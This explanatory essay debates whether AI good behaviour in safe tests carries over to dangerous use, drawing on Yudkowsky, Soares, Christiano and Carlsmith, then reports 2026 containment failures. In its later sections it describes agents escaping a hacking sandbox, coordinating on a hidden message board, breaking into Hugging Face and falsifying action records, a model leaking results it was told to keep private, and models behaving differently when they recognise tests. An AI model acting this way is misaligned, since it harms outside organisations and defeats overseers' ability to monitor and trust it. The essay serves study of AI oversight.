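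Failed tests can still be good evidence of weakness if the testers tried hard to get the system to succeed. They can give it the best available tools, let it make thousands of attempts, and train it on similar tasks. The more of this they do, the less likely a user is to find an ability they missed. But someone may later discover a better method than the ones they tried.

In safety testing, one serious failure proves that a system can behave badly, but no number of passes proves that it can't. Similarly, Butler and Finelli found that experiments on very reliable software could show that an assumption was wrong but never that it was right.

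This makes it hard to know when a system has stopped being passively safe. Developers who believe a system is too weak to do serious damage are relying mainly on its failures, which are weaker evidence than passes. If it later passes a test that shows it could carry out a pivotal act, they will know its weakness no longer protects them, but they will have learned this by running it.

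## Whether good behaviour in safe tests carries over to dangerous use

Passing more tests of one kind can't show that the tests resemble the real task. Yudkowsky thinks tests can't closely resemble a pivotal act, and in *AGI Ruin* he traces most of the danger to this. He calls the problem the "first critical try", meaning the first time anyone runs a system at a level where a failure would kill everyone and leave nobody to correct the mistake.

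### The argument in *AGI Ruin*

The argument takes up point 3 and points 10 to 14 of Yudkowsky's list. It has four premises:

1. Developers can train and test a system only in situations where they would survive its failures.
2. A pivotal act takes place in a situation where they might not.
3. The two situations differ systematically, which machine-learning researchers call a distribution shift.
4. Some faults appear only when failure is no longer survivable.

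If all four are true, a developer could remove every fault that testing revealed and still have a fatal one left.

Developers train an AI system by letting it act, scoring the result, and adjusting the system to raise its score. They can't do this when the bad results include killing or deceiving the people doing the scoring. Training therefore has to start with a system too weak to do serious harm. Yudkowsky sets a low limit on how capable that system can be, because he thinks one much smarter than people would probably be dangerous even if it could only produce text for them to read.

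A system could also be dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe even if nobody told it to carry out a pivotal act. Yudkowsky gives the example of one that could get onto the internet without permission and pay someone to assemble its inventions. The catastrophe could happen during an ordinary test, so developers might reach the first critical try earlier than they planned, without realising it.

He thinks alignment is possible, and that people would work it out if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries. He guesses that with a textbook from a century ahead, listing the simple methods that turned out to work, they could build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He compares this to the history of activation functions, which determine how strongly each unit in a neural network responds to its input. For decades most networks used a complicated and fragile function. Researchers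 later found that a much simpler one, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, worked better. Good methods for alignment may look just as simple in hindsight, but he doubts that developers have decades to find them.

Safe tests can also be repeated far more often than dangerous tasks. A program can play millions of games of Go against itself, but no company can afford a million failed attempts to build nanotechnology. Nobody would get a thousand tries at burning all GPUs either, because other people would notice. A system that did either of these things would be using its skills far outside the situations it had practised in, and its good behaviour would have to carry over just as far. A more intelligent system would also see options that a weaker one had never considered.

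Yudkowsky expects one fault to appear late: a willingness to overpower the system's makers when it has the power to do so. A weaker system never faces that choice, because it would lose. Researchers can train the system to decline in a toy version of the situation, but he expects that this patch would almost certainly fail in a superintelligence. The developers would also be in an unfamiliar situation, and their own working methods might fail.

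Another fault is behaving well to mislead the people and programs judging the system. If nobody knows the order in which a superintelligence's faults will appear, Yudkowsky suggests guessing that this one comes about halfway through, so about half the faults would first appear after the system had a reason to hide them. He also expects many faults to arrive together after a rapid gain in capability. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, and farming didn't immediately change how well they did it. Contraception and many other changes came later, in a single fast burst of technology.

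The dispute is mainly about how different dangerous use would be from safe tests, and how much developers could learn beforehand. Few people on either side think a catastrophe can be rehearsed. But the existence of a difference proves little by itself. Joe Carlsmith, in *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), points out that he can be quite confident his best friend Bob wouldn't kill him given the chance, even if Bob has never had one. Engineers also landed people on the Moon without a fatal first attempt.

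### Whether capability carries over further than alignment

Yudkowsky and Soares trust an AI less than Bob because they think capability generalises further than alignment, meaning that an AI's skills will still work in unfamiliar situations where its good behaviour has broken down.

Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), imagines a company called OpenMind that trains AI systems in video games and simulations. The systems learn to pursue goals that their operators describe in English. They let certain characters remove them from a game and learn not to strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft. They answer moral questions as well as they answer other questions, and the staff conclude that alignment was easy. Then one system becomes able to master real fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology. Its training to accept shutdown stops working, and it starts to deceive its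 operators when that is useful.

Soares calls this change a "sharp left turn". He has in mind the sort of general intelligence that humans have and chimpanzees don't, and the change can happen without the system rewriting itself.

His explanation, which Yudkowsky shares, is that feedback from the world corrects wrong beliefs but not wrong goals. If a system misjudges how much weight a bridge can bear, the bridge falls and training can correct the error. But a system that wants to help the town and one that only wants a high score may build the same sound bridge, and training that rewards sound bridges would reward both equally. Many kinds of training also teach systems the same ways to think accurately, while no similarly strong pressure moves their goals towards their developers' goals. And since staying switched on helps with almost any goal, a system that reasons better has more incentive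 to get around its training to accept shutdown.

Human evolution is their main example here too. Hunger and sexual desire led our ancestors to survive and have children, even though they didn't reason about genes. When people became able to reason about genetic fitness, they didn't adopt it as their goal, but continued to enjoy good food and invented condoms.

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano agrees that an AI system will learn how the world works more robustly than it learns a trait like niceness. But he considers natural selection a weak comparison for training, because developers can shape training deliberately, and he prefers the comparison with animal breeding. If someone had bred humans to be friendly and to accept correction, he thinks they would quite likely have those traits across the present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly humans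 kept running the breeding programme carefully, he thinks it might keep working until people's abilities were far beyond those of humans today.

A commenter on Soares's post argued that a system could become a superhuman scientist long before it began resisting shutdown, even if good science and the determined pursuit of goals depend on the same underlying kind of reasoning. As an analogy, the commenter imagined someone before the industrial revolution arguing that, because matter and energy are fundamentally the same, people who learned to harness vast amounts of energy would soon be able to create vast amounts of matter. The premise is true, but making even a human-sized pile of matter takes far more energy than people can produce.

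Some people claim the opposite, that alignment generalises further than capability. This is somewhat plausible, since a person can want to cure cancer without any idea how to do it. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a review of this debate, traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how closely people will supervise AI systems, and its conclusion is mostly pessimistic. Supervision probably matters a great deal, because people can keep correcting a system whose work they check every hour, while one that works alone for months has much more opportunity to drift.

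Rewarding results can't by itself separate motives that lead to the same results. But that doesn't mean the difference will stay hidden until one sudden leap. Evolution is poor evidence that it will, because evolution couldn't look ahead, examine what it had produced, or change its methods when something went wrong.

### What developers can learn beforehand

Christiano agrees that developers have to get alignment right on the first critical try. But he objects that Yudkowsky often moves from this to the claim that they can't learn anything from experiments and failures before then. Researchers already have small-scale models of alignment failures, standards they can't yet meet for understanding a system's internal workings, and theoretical questions they can't yet answer. They can work on all of these by trial and error without risking a catastrophe.

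Christiano concedes that nothing forces AI companies to do this work. A rocket company must stop its rockets from exploding before it can sell many launches, but an AI company can probably build valuable products without solving alignment. It could then go on to build AGI before anyone knew which experiments resembled the real danger. He concludes that the first critical try makes the problem vastly harder for institutions, but not so much harder scientifically.

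He also rejects the idea that AI will go from low to high intelligence in one drastic shift. He says that in every foreseeable way of building AI, developers keep training a system as its intelligence gradually increases. Good behaviour would then only have to carry over to a slightly more intelligent system at each step.

To see how much staged testing could help, suppose a developer builds ten systems, each somewhat more capable than the last, and only the tenth is dangerous. Each step has a 5% chance of making the existing safety methods fail. If the developer couldn't check any of the systems along the way, the chance that the methods would still work on the tenth would be only about 60%. If failures in the first nine were harmless and visible, the developer could repair them as they appeared, leaving only the 5% risk at the last step. This calculation assumes that the last step is like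 the others, which Yudkowsky disputes.

Yudkowsky dismisses the hope that a system could do safe tasks millions of times in training and then build nanotechnology. Christiano replies that people are unlikely to build that kind of system. He expects early systems to carry out large projects by combining skills from small tasks, in which case nobody will need to practise a whole project a million times.

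This would make more of the work familiar, but the finished project might still give a system power that none of the practice tasks had. Safely designing a million pumps and valves would prepare a system well to design another, but that record would be a much poorer guide to how it would behave once it controlled the factory.

Yudkowsky often imagines systems that conceal what they can do and wait for an opportunity. Christiano answers that developers constantly train AI systems to do impressive things, so training would weed out systems that held back. This is a good reason to expect some warning of dangerous abilities, but it is less reassuring about goals, because a system could do impressive work while waiting for a chance to seize control. Christiano accepts that a sufficiently capable system with almost any motive might score well in training, since scoring well would preserve its influence.

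Yudkowsky and Christiano both think researchers could create some of the later faults early to study them. Yudkowsky thinks this would be enough only if people forecast every dangerous fault, reproduced it in the right form, and found solutions that still worked on the real version. Christiano is more hopeful, especially about deception. He says that if developers fail to solve deception, they die whatever other faults they missed, but if they solve it, they can study the other faults in a system that isn't hiding them. So he doesn't think the possibility of hidden faults changes the overall odds much.

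His reasoning works if developers can tell whether they have succeeded. A method that appeared to stop deception, but had only made it harder to detect, would leave them wrongly confident. They would then study the remaining faults using evidence that the system had shaped.

### Before and After

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares call the period when people can learn from an AI's failures "Before" and the period when a failure would kill them "After". *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the book's online supplement, explains why studying an AI's internal workings Before might not be enough. An AI's mind will probably change a lot as it becomes superintelligent, and any smarter successors it creates are likely to differ from it internally. People who rely on the earlier findings therefore also rely on a theory of how minds change in between. The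 first real test of that theory comes when the AI has a genuine opportunity to betray them.

In *More Was Possible*, her review for *Asterisk*, Collier found the book significantly less coherent than its authors' earlier writing. She later withdrew her most extreme wording about a sudden explosion of intelligence, but she still thought the book's scenario makes sense only if there is a fairly radical break between the first AGI and the systems before it, because otherwise people would have had experience with systems nearly as capable. A review in Lawfare identifies three questions the book leaves open: what happens before the first superhuman AI, how hard alignment is, and whether a misaligned AI would actually succeed in overthrowing humanity.

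In the LessWrong discussion of *More Was Possible*, a commenter replied that even the book's story of extinction doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. Its fictional AI, Sable, considers improving itself rapidly but decides it can't yet, because it hasn't solved its own alignment problem. Another commenter quoted the authors' supplement, where they write that thresholds don't matter much to their argument.

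A commenter on *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argued that gradual progress doesn't remove the problem, because people would still have to apply lessons learned while they could observe their failures to a period in which "failure kills the observer".

This answers critics who think that gradual progress removes the first critical try. But lessons from just below the dangerous level could still be useful just above it. How useful they are depends on how much changes between the two levels, so the other arguments, about new options and about goals that fail to carry over, are still needed.

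### From safe inputs to dangerous ones

Carlsmith calls a situation a "dangerous input" if it gives an AI a genuine opportunity to go rogue, for example by escaping its developers' control. His plan has four steps. Developers get the system to follow instructions on safe inputs, make sure it isn't faking good behaviour there, establish that it will also follow instructions on dangerous inputs, and give it instructions that rule out going rogue. He thinks the instructions are comparatively easy to write and that ruling out faking is probably the hardest step.

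If a system isn't faking good behaviour, developers can learn a lot by testing whether its behaviour on some safe inputs carries over to others. Carlsmith imagines an AI with a button that would give it more computing power, which would help with many kinds of task. The developers want to know whether it will leave the button alone when it first meets fans of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team, but they can't train or test it with those fans. They can train it not to press the button with other people, leaving fans of the Jets, Patriots and Bills out of the training, and then check how it behaves when it first meets each group. If it leaves the button alone every time, it will probably do so with Dolphins fans too.

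The method works because Dolphins fans are much like Jets fans, but Carlsmith acknowledges that a real opportunity to seize power may be unlike anything developers can safely offer. Developers could give a system small amounts of new power and watch how it behaves, though a small amount might lack whatever matters about a large one.

Developers might instead try to convince a system that it had a real chance to escape when it didn't. If this worked reliably, they could safely observe its behaviour on apparently dangerous inputs. Carlsmith doesn't think they can count on it, because a system smarter than its testers would probably recognise the pretence. Detecting a scheming system wouldn't be enough either, because training it until the detector found nothing might only teach it to hide its scheming better. He thinks this is less likely if developers keep the detector out of training and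 use it only to check the results.

He also advises them, where possible, not to increase a system's capability at the same time as giving it dangerous options. He compares this to giving a person who seems extremely nice, and isn't deceiving you, a chance to kill you and steal your money. Their behaviour is much harder to predict if you first give them a new intelligence-enhancing drug. Developers who raise a system's capability only on safe inputs can test the stronger version before they rely on it. Keeping the inputs safe gets harder as systems improve, because a system that is extremely good at hacking or persuasion may find dangerous options almost anywhere.

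Carlsmith thinks people often ask too much of alignment by imagining that an AI's good behaviour must last while it turns itself into a vastly more powerful superintelligence. If a safe AI would refuse to do that without permission, its good behaviour only has to last long enough for it to refuse. Developers could then use safe systems to help make the next generation safe. Each generation would still bring new critical tries, and the risks would add up. With five such tries, each with an independent 95% chance of success, the chance that all would succeed is about 77%.

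In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (November 2025), Carlsmith adds that an AI's motives needn't be human or exactly right. Image classifiers make some mistakes that people wouldn't, yet they can be reliable enough to use on pictures unlike those in their training. Similarly, an AI with strange motives only has to reject the dangerous options it encounters. The comparison is less reassuring when a single mistake could be fatal. Carlsmith, who was about to start a job at Anthropic, still called relying on such systems extremely dangerous.

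### What experiments have found

In the same essay, Carlsmith points out that fairly basic training has taught current models good behaviour that carries over reasonably well to somewhat unfamiliar situations. He complains that people worried about alignment often count bad behaviour in new situations as evidence that alignment is hard, but don't count good behaviour as evidence that it is easier. Both should count, though neither comes from a system that could have taken over the world.

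One experiment suggests that training a model in one behaviour can affect very different ones. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained language models to write flawed code. The models also produced statements that they were Nazis and behaved badly in other ways. The hopeful interpretation is that training a model to behave well in one respect might improve its behaviour in many others.

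In *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, another page of their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares call this result a minor positive update, because relatively weak AI systems may be more useful than they had expected. But they doubt that the "goodness" inside such a model is real, or that the result matters much for superintelligence. The experiment can't resolve these doubts, because a rough idea of goodness could be enough for a chatbot but disastrous in a system that reshaped the world to fit it.

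In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reported a more direct test of whether training against deception carries over. They taught OpenAI's o3 model to reason about a set of written rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking instructions or withholding important information. Across more than 180 test environments that differed from its training, the model's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%.

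The researchers couldn't be sure that all of this improvement was real. Models sometimes recognised in their written reasoning that they were being tested (evaluation awareness), and models that were more aware of the test took fewer covert actions. In one experimental training run, evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%.

How much this distorts a test depends on how often the model recognises one. Suppose, for illustration, that a model misbehaves in 1% of situations it believes are real and never misbehaves when it recognises a test. Testers would then measure 1% multiplied by the share of tests it failed to recognise:

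| Share of tests the model recognises | Misbehaviour that testers measure | Real rate divided by measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.98% | 1.02 |
| 20.6% | 0.79% | 1.26 |
| 90% | 0.10% | 10 |
| 99% | 0.01% | 100 |

If a model recognises 20.6% of tests, the measured rate is still fairly close to the real one. Under the same assumptions, it would have to recognise about 97% of tests for awareness alone to explain a fall from 13% to 0.4%, so the training probably did change the model's behaviour. But models may recognise tests without saying so in their written reasoning. They may also be especially likely to recognise the tests that matter most, since a chance to take over a laboratory is harder to make believable than a request to correct a spreadsheet.

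By early 2026, evaluation awareness was making some tests hard to interpret. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic published with the model in February, describes preliminary tests by Apollo. Apollo saw no flagrant misalignment, but it found so much evaluation awareness that it didn't think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. It decided not to give a formal assessment. That decision is evidence that good results had become less informative, but not that the model was misaligned.

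These findings support Yudkowsky's claim that tests differ from real use in ways that matter. They also support Christiano's claim that people can study such problems in advance, because researchers found and measured this one in systems that couldn't yet kill everyone. It is less clear whether researchers can solve it. More realistic tests may help for a while, but a more capable model may also be better at telling tests from real use.

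### What each side would expect to see

Soares expects AI systems to do better and better on measures of alignment before the sharp left turn, giving people a false sense of security. He says in advance that good answers to moral questions wouldn't reassure him much. He answers the objection that this makes his view impossible to refute by saying that a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind. So could watching AI systems pass certain levels of capability without a sharp left turn, although he can't specify those levels beforehand. He admits that, inconveniently, most of the warning evidence he expects has already appeared, so people who aren't convinced by now will probably stay unconvinced until it is too late.

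Christiano expects dangerous abilities to appear first in weaker forms, and he thinks researchers should be able to produce and study deception in systems that can't yet do much harm with it. The incidents of 2026, in which AI agents broke into real organisations' systems during tests, fit this expectation because people survived them and could investigate. They are also consistent with Yudkowsky's view, since he too expects people to learn from weaker systems. Christiano thought in 2022 that if Yudkowsky had been making concrete predictions over the previous ten years, many of them would have been less accurate than those of people with views closer to Christiano's.

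Carlsmith hopes that instruction-following will keep carrying over at least as well as it has so far, up to the point where AI systems can do a lot of useful alignment research. If he is right, existing safety methods should need adjusting for each new generation, but not replacing completely.

Developers could gather evidence by using weaker models to predict how stronger ones will behave, and recording the predictions before they test the stronger models. It would be strong evidence for Soares's view if several safety methods suddenly failed together after a jump in capability, in a system still too weak to cause a catastrophe. A long run of accurate predictions would favour Christiano's and Carlsmith's views. It would be less persuasive to someone who expects the failure only when a system can actually overpower its makers, because no safe test can include that situation.

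## How developers stage tests and releases, and where the limits failed

AI companies already test their systems in stages, although it is still unsettled how far good behaviour carries over. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages. In research, the company trains and tests a model in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. In internal deployment, its employees use the model for practical work. In external deployment, people and organisations outside the company get access. OpenAI carries out a safety review before a model moves to the next stage.

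OpenAI relies most on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it is least sure how the model will behave. As the model gets wider access, the company depends more on the model's own alignment and on controls in the products around it. Even in internal deployment, employees can give a model access to the wider internet, the company's code and its Slack messages, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the same policy.

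### Ordering by access and hazard

OpenAI's stages change who uses the system and what it can access, while moving from questions to proofs to physical tasks changes what the system has to do. A model could do the same task at every OpenAI stage, such as proving theorems or looking for security flaws.

The two ways of ordering tests can conflict. Developers need to know early whether a model can break into computers, because that determines which safeguards it needs. They also switch off some of the protections customers would have in place, to find out the most the model can do. A developer may therefore run one of its most hazardous tests while it still knows little about the model. The best-known incident of 2026 began with such a test.

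### Thresholds that trigger safeguards

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer promises to take extra precautions. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two, High and Critical. OpenAI does not release a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, even if the company has no plans to release it.

For hacking, OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* defines a High model as one that can develop working attacks on well-defended systems using previously unknown flaws, or can meaningfully help with complex, stealthy break-ins. A Critical model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems by itself, or can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal.

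An internal group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees them. The thresholds therefore bind the company only as far as its own leaders and board enforce them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, compared developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that they set conditions for halting development if safeguards were inadequate.

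Companies can also rewrite those conditions. Anthropic used to promise that it would pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that promise in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. One rationale for the change is that a company that pauses alone may only hand the lead to a less careful one. But outsiders would most want the promise in a close race, when it no longer applies.

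Developers also differ in how they restrict a dangerous model. In April 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public and relied on safeguards to refuse worrying hacking requests from anyone it hadn't vetted. Anthropic withheld Mythos, which had similar hacking skills, from the public. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that experts at the UK's AI Security Institute took six hours to find a universal way around GPT-5.5's safeguards. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem, but the institute couldn't properly test the final safeguards released to the public.

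### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's next major model, Astra, went through these procedures in about four weeks. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking. Without waiting for proof, the company paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. It also began monitoring every use in which the model could act as an agent, working through a task by itself using tools.

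Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a wider slowdown. The company had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run and much of the work on Astra were still on hold.

OpenAI estimated that monitoring under the new safeguards added about 20% to the computing used by the monitored models. If staff could not establish within 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious kind was a false alarm, they were expected to pause the activity.

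OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first Critical model. Astra had scored 100% on a test of attacks using known security flaws. Since the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 more recently published flaws. Astra again did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had known about. In expert-led assessments, it also broke through the defences of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

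The company then had to show that it could contain these abilities. In tests that tried to trick the models into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. If attempts were independent, someone who made 20 would have about an 83% chance of getting past Astra's refusals at least once. Preventing misuse therefore depends heavily on the separate programs that check conversations for it, and on how quickly OpenAI acts against suspicious accounts.

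OpenAI also tested whether Astra would cheat. It gave Sol and Astra very hard or impossible tasks and left the surrounding security systems as tempting targets. Sol tried to reach the targets in 56% of the tests that simulated the original conditions, but Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but the strength of the evidence depends on the number of tests. By the rule of three, 100 such tests without an attempt would only put the rate below about 3%. OpenAI had also based the test on an incident it had just studied, and Astra might have recognised it as a test.

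On 3 September, OpenAI began releasing Astra to a limited group of organisations. It restricted Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers and planned to extend access later to people who defend computer systems. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards could mistakenly slow or stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

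Because of the threshold, a preliminary result led OpenAI to stop work it would otherwise have continued. But reaching Critical delayed Astra by weeks at most, and OpenAI, which wanted to sell the model, also decided when the safeguards were good enough.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, a month before the Astra announcement, the company's models broke out of a hacking evaluation and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The main cause was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

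Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark called ExploitGym on 8 July, intending to keep each one isolated. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. Roughly 700 took part in the attack. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, both safety organisations.

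The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They later gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring didn't raise the alarm until 19 July, and the company connected its models to the attack the next day.

Many of the agents had tasks they couldn't do. The benchmark had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board came from those 198. Like the broom in the cauldron example, the agents had no good reason to stop. They rarely gave up, and some tried riskier methods as they kept working.

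Most of the agents had already obtained the answers by cheating. But they had read about the benchmark online and concluded that an automated scorer would check how they got them. Wijk and colleagues think the agents broke into another company mainly to find out how that scorer worked, not to steal answers. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the break-in did not improve their scores. Better protection for the answer key would not have removed this motive.

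The agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One agent hesitated until another posted "GO" on the message board, which it treated as permission. A small minority refused to take part and called the activity unethical, but over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined it.

The incident also meant that the test scores no longer measured what one model could do by itself. OpenAI intended each agent's attempt to be a separate trial, but agents shared discoveries, and some sacrificed their own tasks to gain information for the rest. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, agents also falsified part of the record of their actions. These changes were small, and the agents seemed to be trying to fool the automated scorer rather than people, but incident investigators use the same records.

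### Warnings and remedies

OpenAI had several chances to prevent the intrusion. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. In late May, one team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. In early July, security staff responded to an outage by rebuilding the affected service, which incidentally erased the messages. But the leaders of that response didn't understand what the agents had been doing. Testing resumed, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board.

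OpenAI had tested the sandbox beforehand and considered it sound, but the agents got out by combining previously unknown flaws. The company had also run these evaluations without its usual monitors and other production safeguards. When it later ran similar tests with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack surrounding systems fell by a factor of more than 100. This suggests that the safeguards work well against this behaviour, but it also means that OpenAI had been testing its models in a far more dangerous form than the one customers use.

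The remedies included stronger isolation, wider monitoring, and clearer rules about who can stop a run. OpenAI is also changing its training to reward models for recognising that a task is impossible and stopping safely.

OpenAI tested the new monitoring by replaying the recorded activity from July. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they had broken into Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but the engineers already knew what had happened and had been improving their monitors accordingly.

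On 20 September, a model in training exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. The monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The isolation had failed again, but this time people found out while the run was still going. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It now also has a central control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

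After July, OpenAI reduced the number of services through which a model in training might reach the internet, but kept some for purposes such as logging. During the pause, it used teams of AI agents to attack its own defences. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found weaknesses in almost every remaining service. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and now trains its frontier models with no live internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) dates the restart to 1 October.

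### Other failures of containment

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, some dating back to April. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* links the case to OpenAI's; both companies had trusted boundaries that didn't hold.

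A model can also escape after it has moved on to internal use. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* describes an unreleased OpenAI model, known for its mathematics, that was supposed to keep its benchmark results private but hacked its way onto the internet and published them. OpenAI withdrew the model from internal use over this and other incidents.

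Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared such incidents to a test flight in which a new aeroplane falls on people who weren't even passengers. Staged release assumes that the early stages endanger few people besides the developer, but in these cases outsiders were harmed before the public could use the model. Internal models can also affect later ones, because companies use them to write code for AI research. A model that quietly altered experimental results could mislead the people deciding whether its successor was safe.

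Nobody has a good estimate of how common these failures are. In August, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reported that METR had documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results. OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. In November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general cited 80 incidents that he said showed a loss of control. These totals count different things, and calculating a failure rate from any of them would also require knowing how many runs could have produced an incident but didn't.

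### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October, but the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that the company was shelving the release. OpenAI later confirmed that it was holding the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

This is the clearest example so far of staged testing working as intended. Developers found the fault before release and gave up a planned product because of it.

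On 1 September, OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date, partly because it was much better at staying within its authorised scope. By the end of the month, the company had found that it couldn't rely on a later version to stay within scope.

When a company shelves a public release, the model stays on its computers. If employees keep using it, the remaining risk comes from internal deployment, which needs its own safeguards.

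### Safety cases for training runs

OpenAI's next proposal would require a developer to make a safety argument before continuing a training run. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already argued that AI developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or release.

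On 28 September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documents would be full safety cases, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star". It doubted that AI safety cases could yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because AI systems become complex in new ways at each level of capability.

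The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises the guidelines. Developers should remove training tasks that reward cheating and penalise models that try to tamper with a test. They should keep records of the agents' actions in storage that nobody can edit afterwards, a direct response to the falsified transcripts in July. Monitors should be able to pause a run automatically before it does harm.

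Two of the guidelines deal with models that behave well only when tested. One is for developers to measure how often a model recognises a test, and to set a rate at which the run cannot go ahead. The other is to withhold the model's step-by-step reasoning from the programs that grade its work, so that training doesn't teach the model to hide bad plans from the monitors.

A safety case could improve on a list of passed tests by making developers state the assumptions that connect those tests to real use. If a model did not attack its surroundings in an evaluation, for example, the developer would have to explain why training is similar enough to expect the same behaviour there, and a reviewer could challenge that explanation. Before July, a safety case would have had to claim that the sandbox was secure and that agents couldn't communicate. A sceptical reader with the reports from late May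 could have shown that both claims were false.

But an argument's reliability depends on who checks it. OpenAI's own September guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not internal or external deployment. By November, the company said it had added safety cases to its process. If the managers who write a safety case also judge it and bear the consequences of a delay, they may accept weak points that an outsider would not.

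### Outside evaluators

OpenAI has given some outsiders limited access. To investigate the Hugging Face incident, Wijk and his colleagues spent six days at the company and took no payment. They received more than a thousand complete transcripts. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, so they couldn't investigate most of the missed warnings. The company could also remove non-public information from what they published.

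METR and Redwood also each sent a researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring system between 21 July and 11 August. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI told them that it had repaired those affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this. The public got a broad summary of their 61-page report, which OpenAI received in full. Two researchers found serious flaws within three weeks in a system meant to catch other failures, which is a strong argument for giving outside evaluators this kind of access.

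In September, Anthropic pledged to embed independent evaluators with the access of an employee. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match it. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, linking them to its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between the US government and AI companies. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describe what each will do:

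| Evaluator | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Bad behaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that existing tests missed | One training run at first, with a second assessment still under discussion |
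| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some publication |

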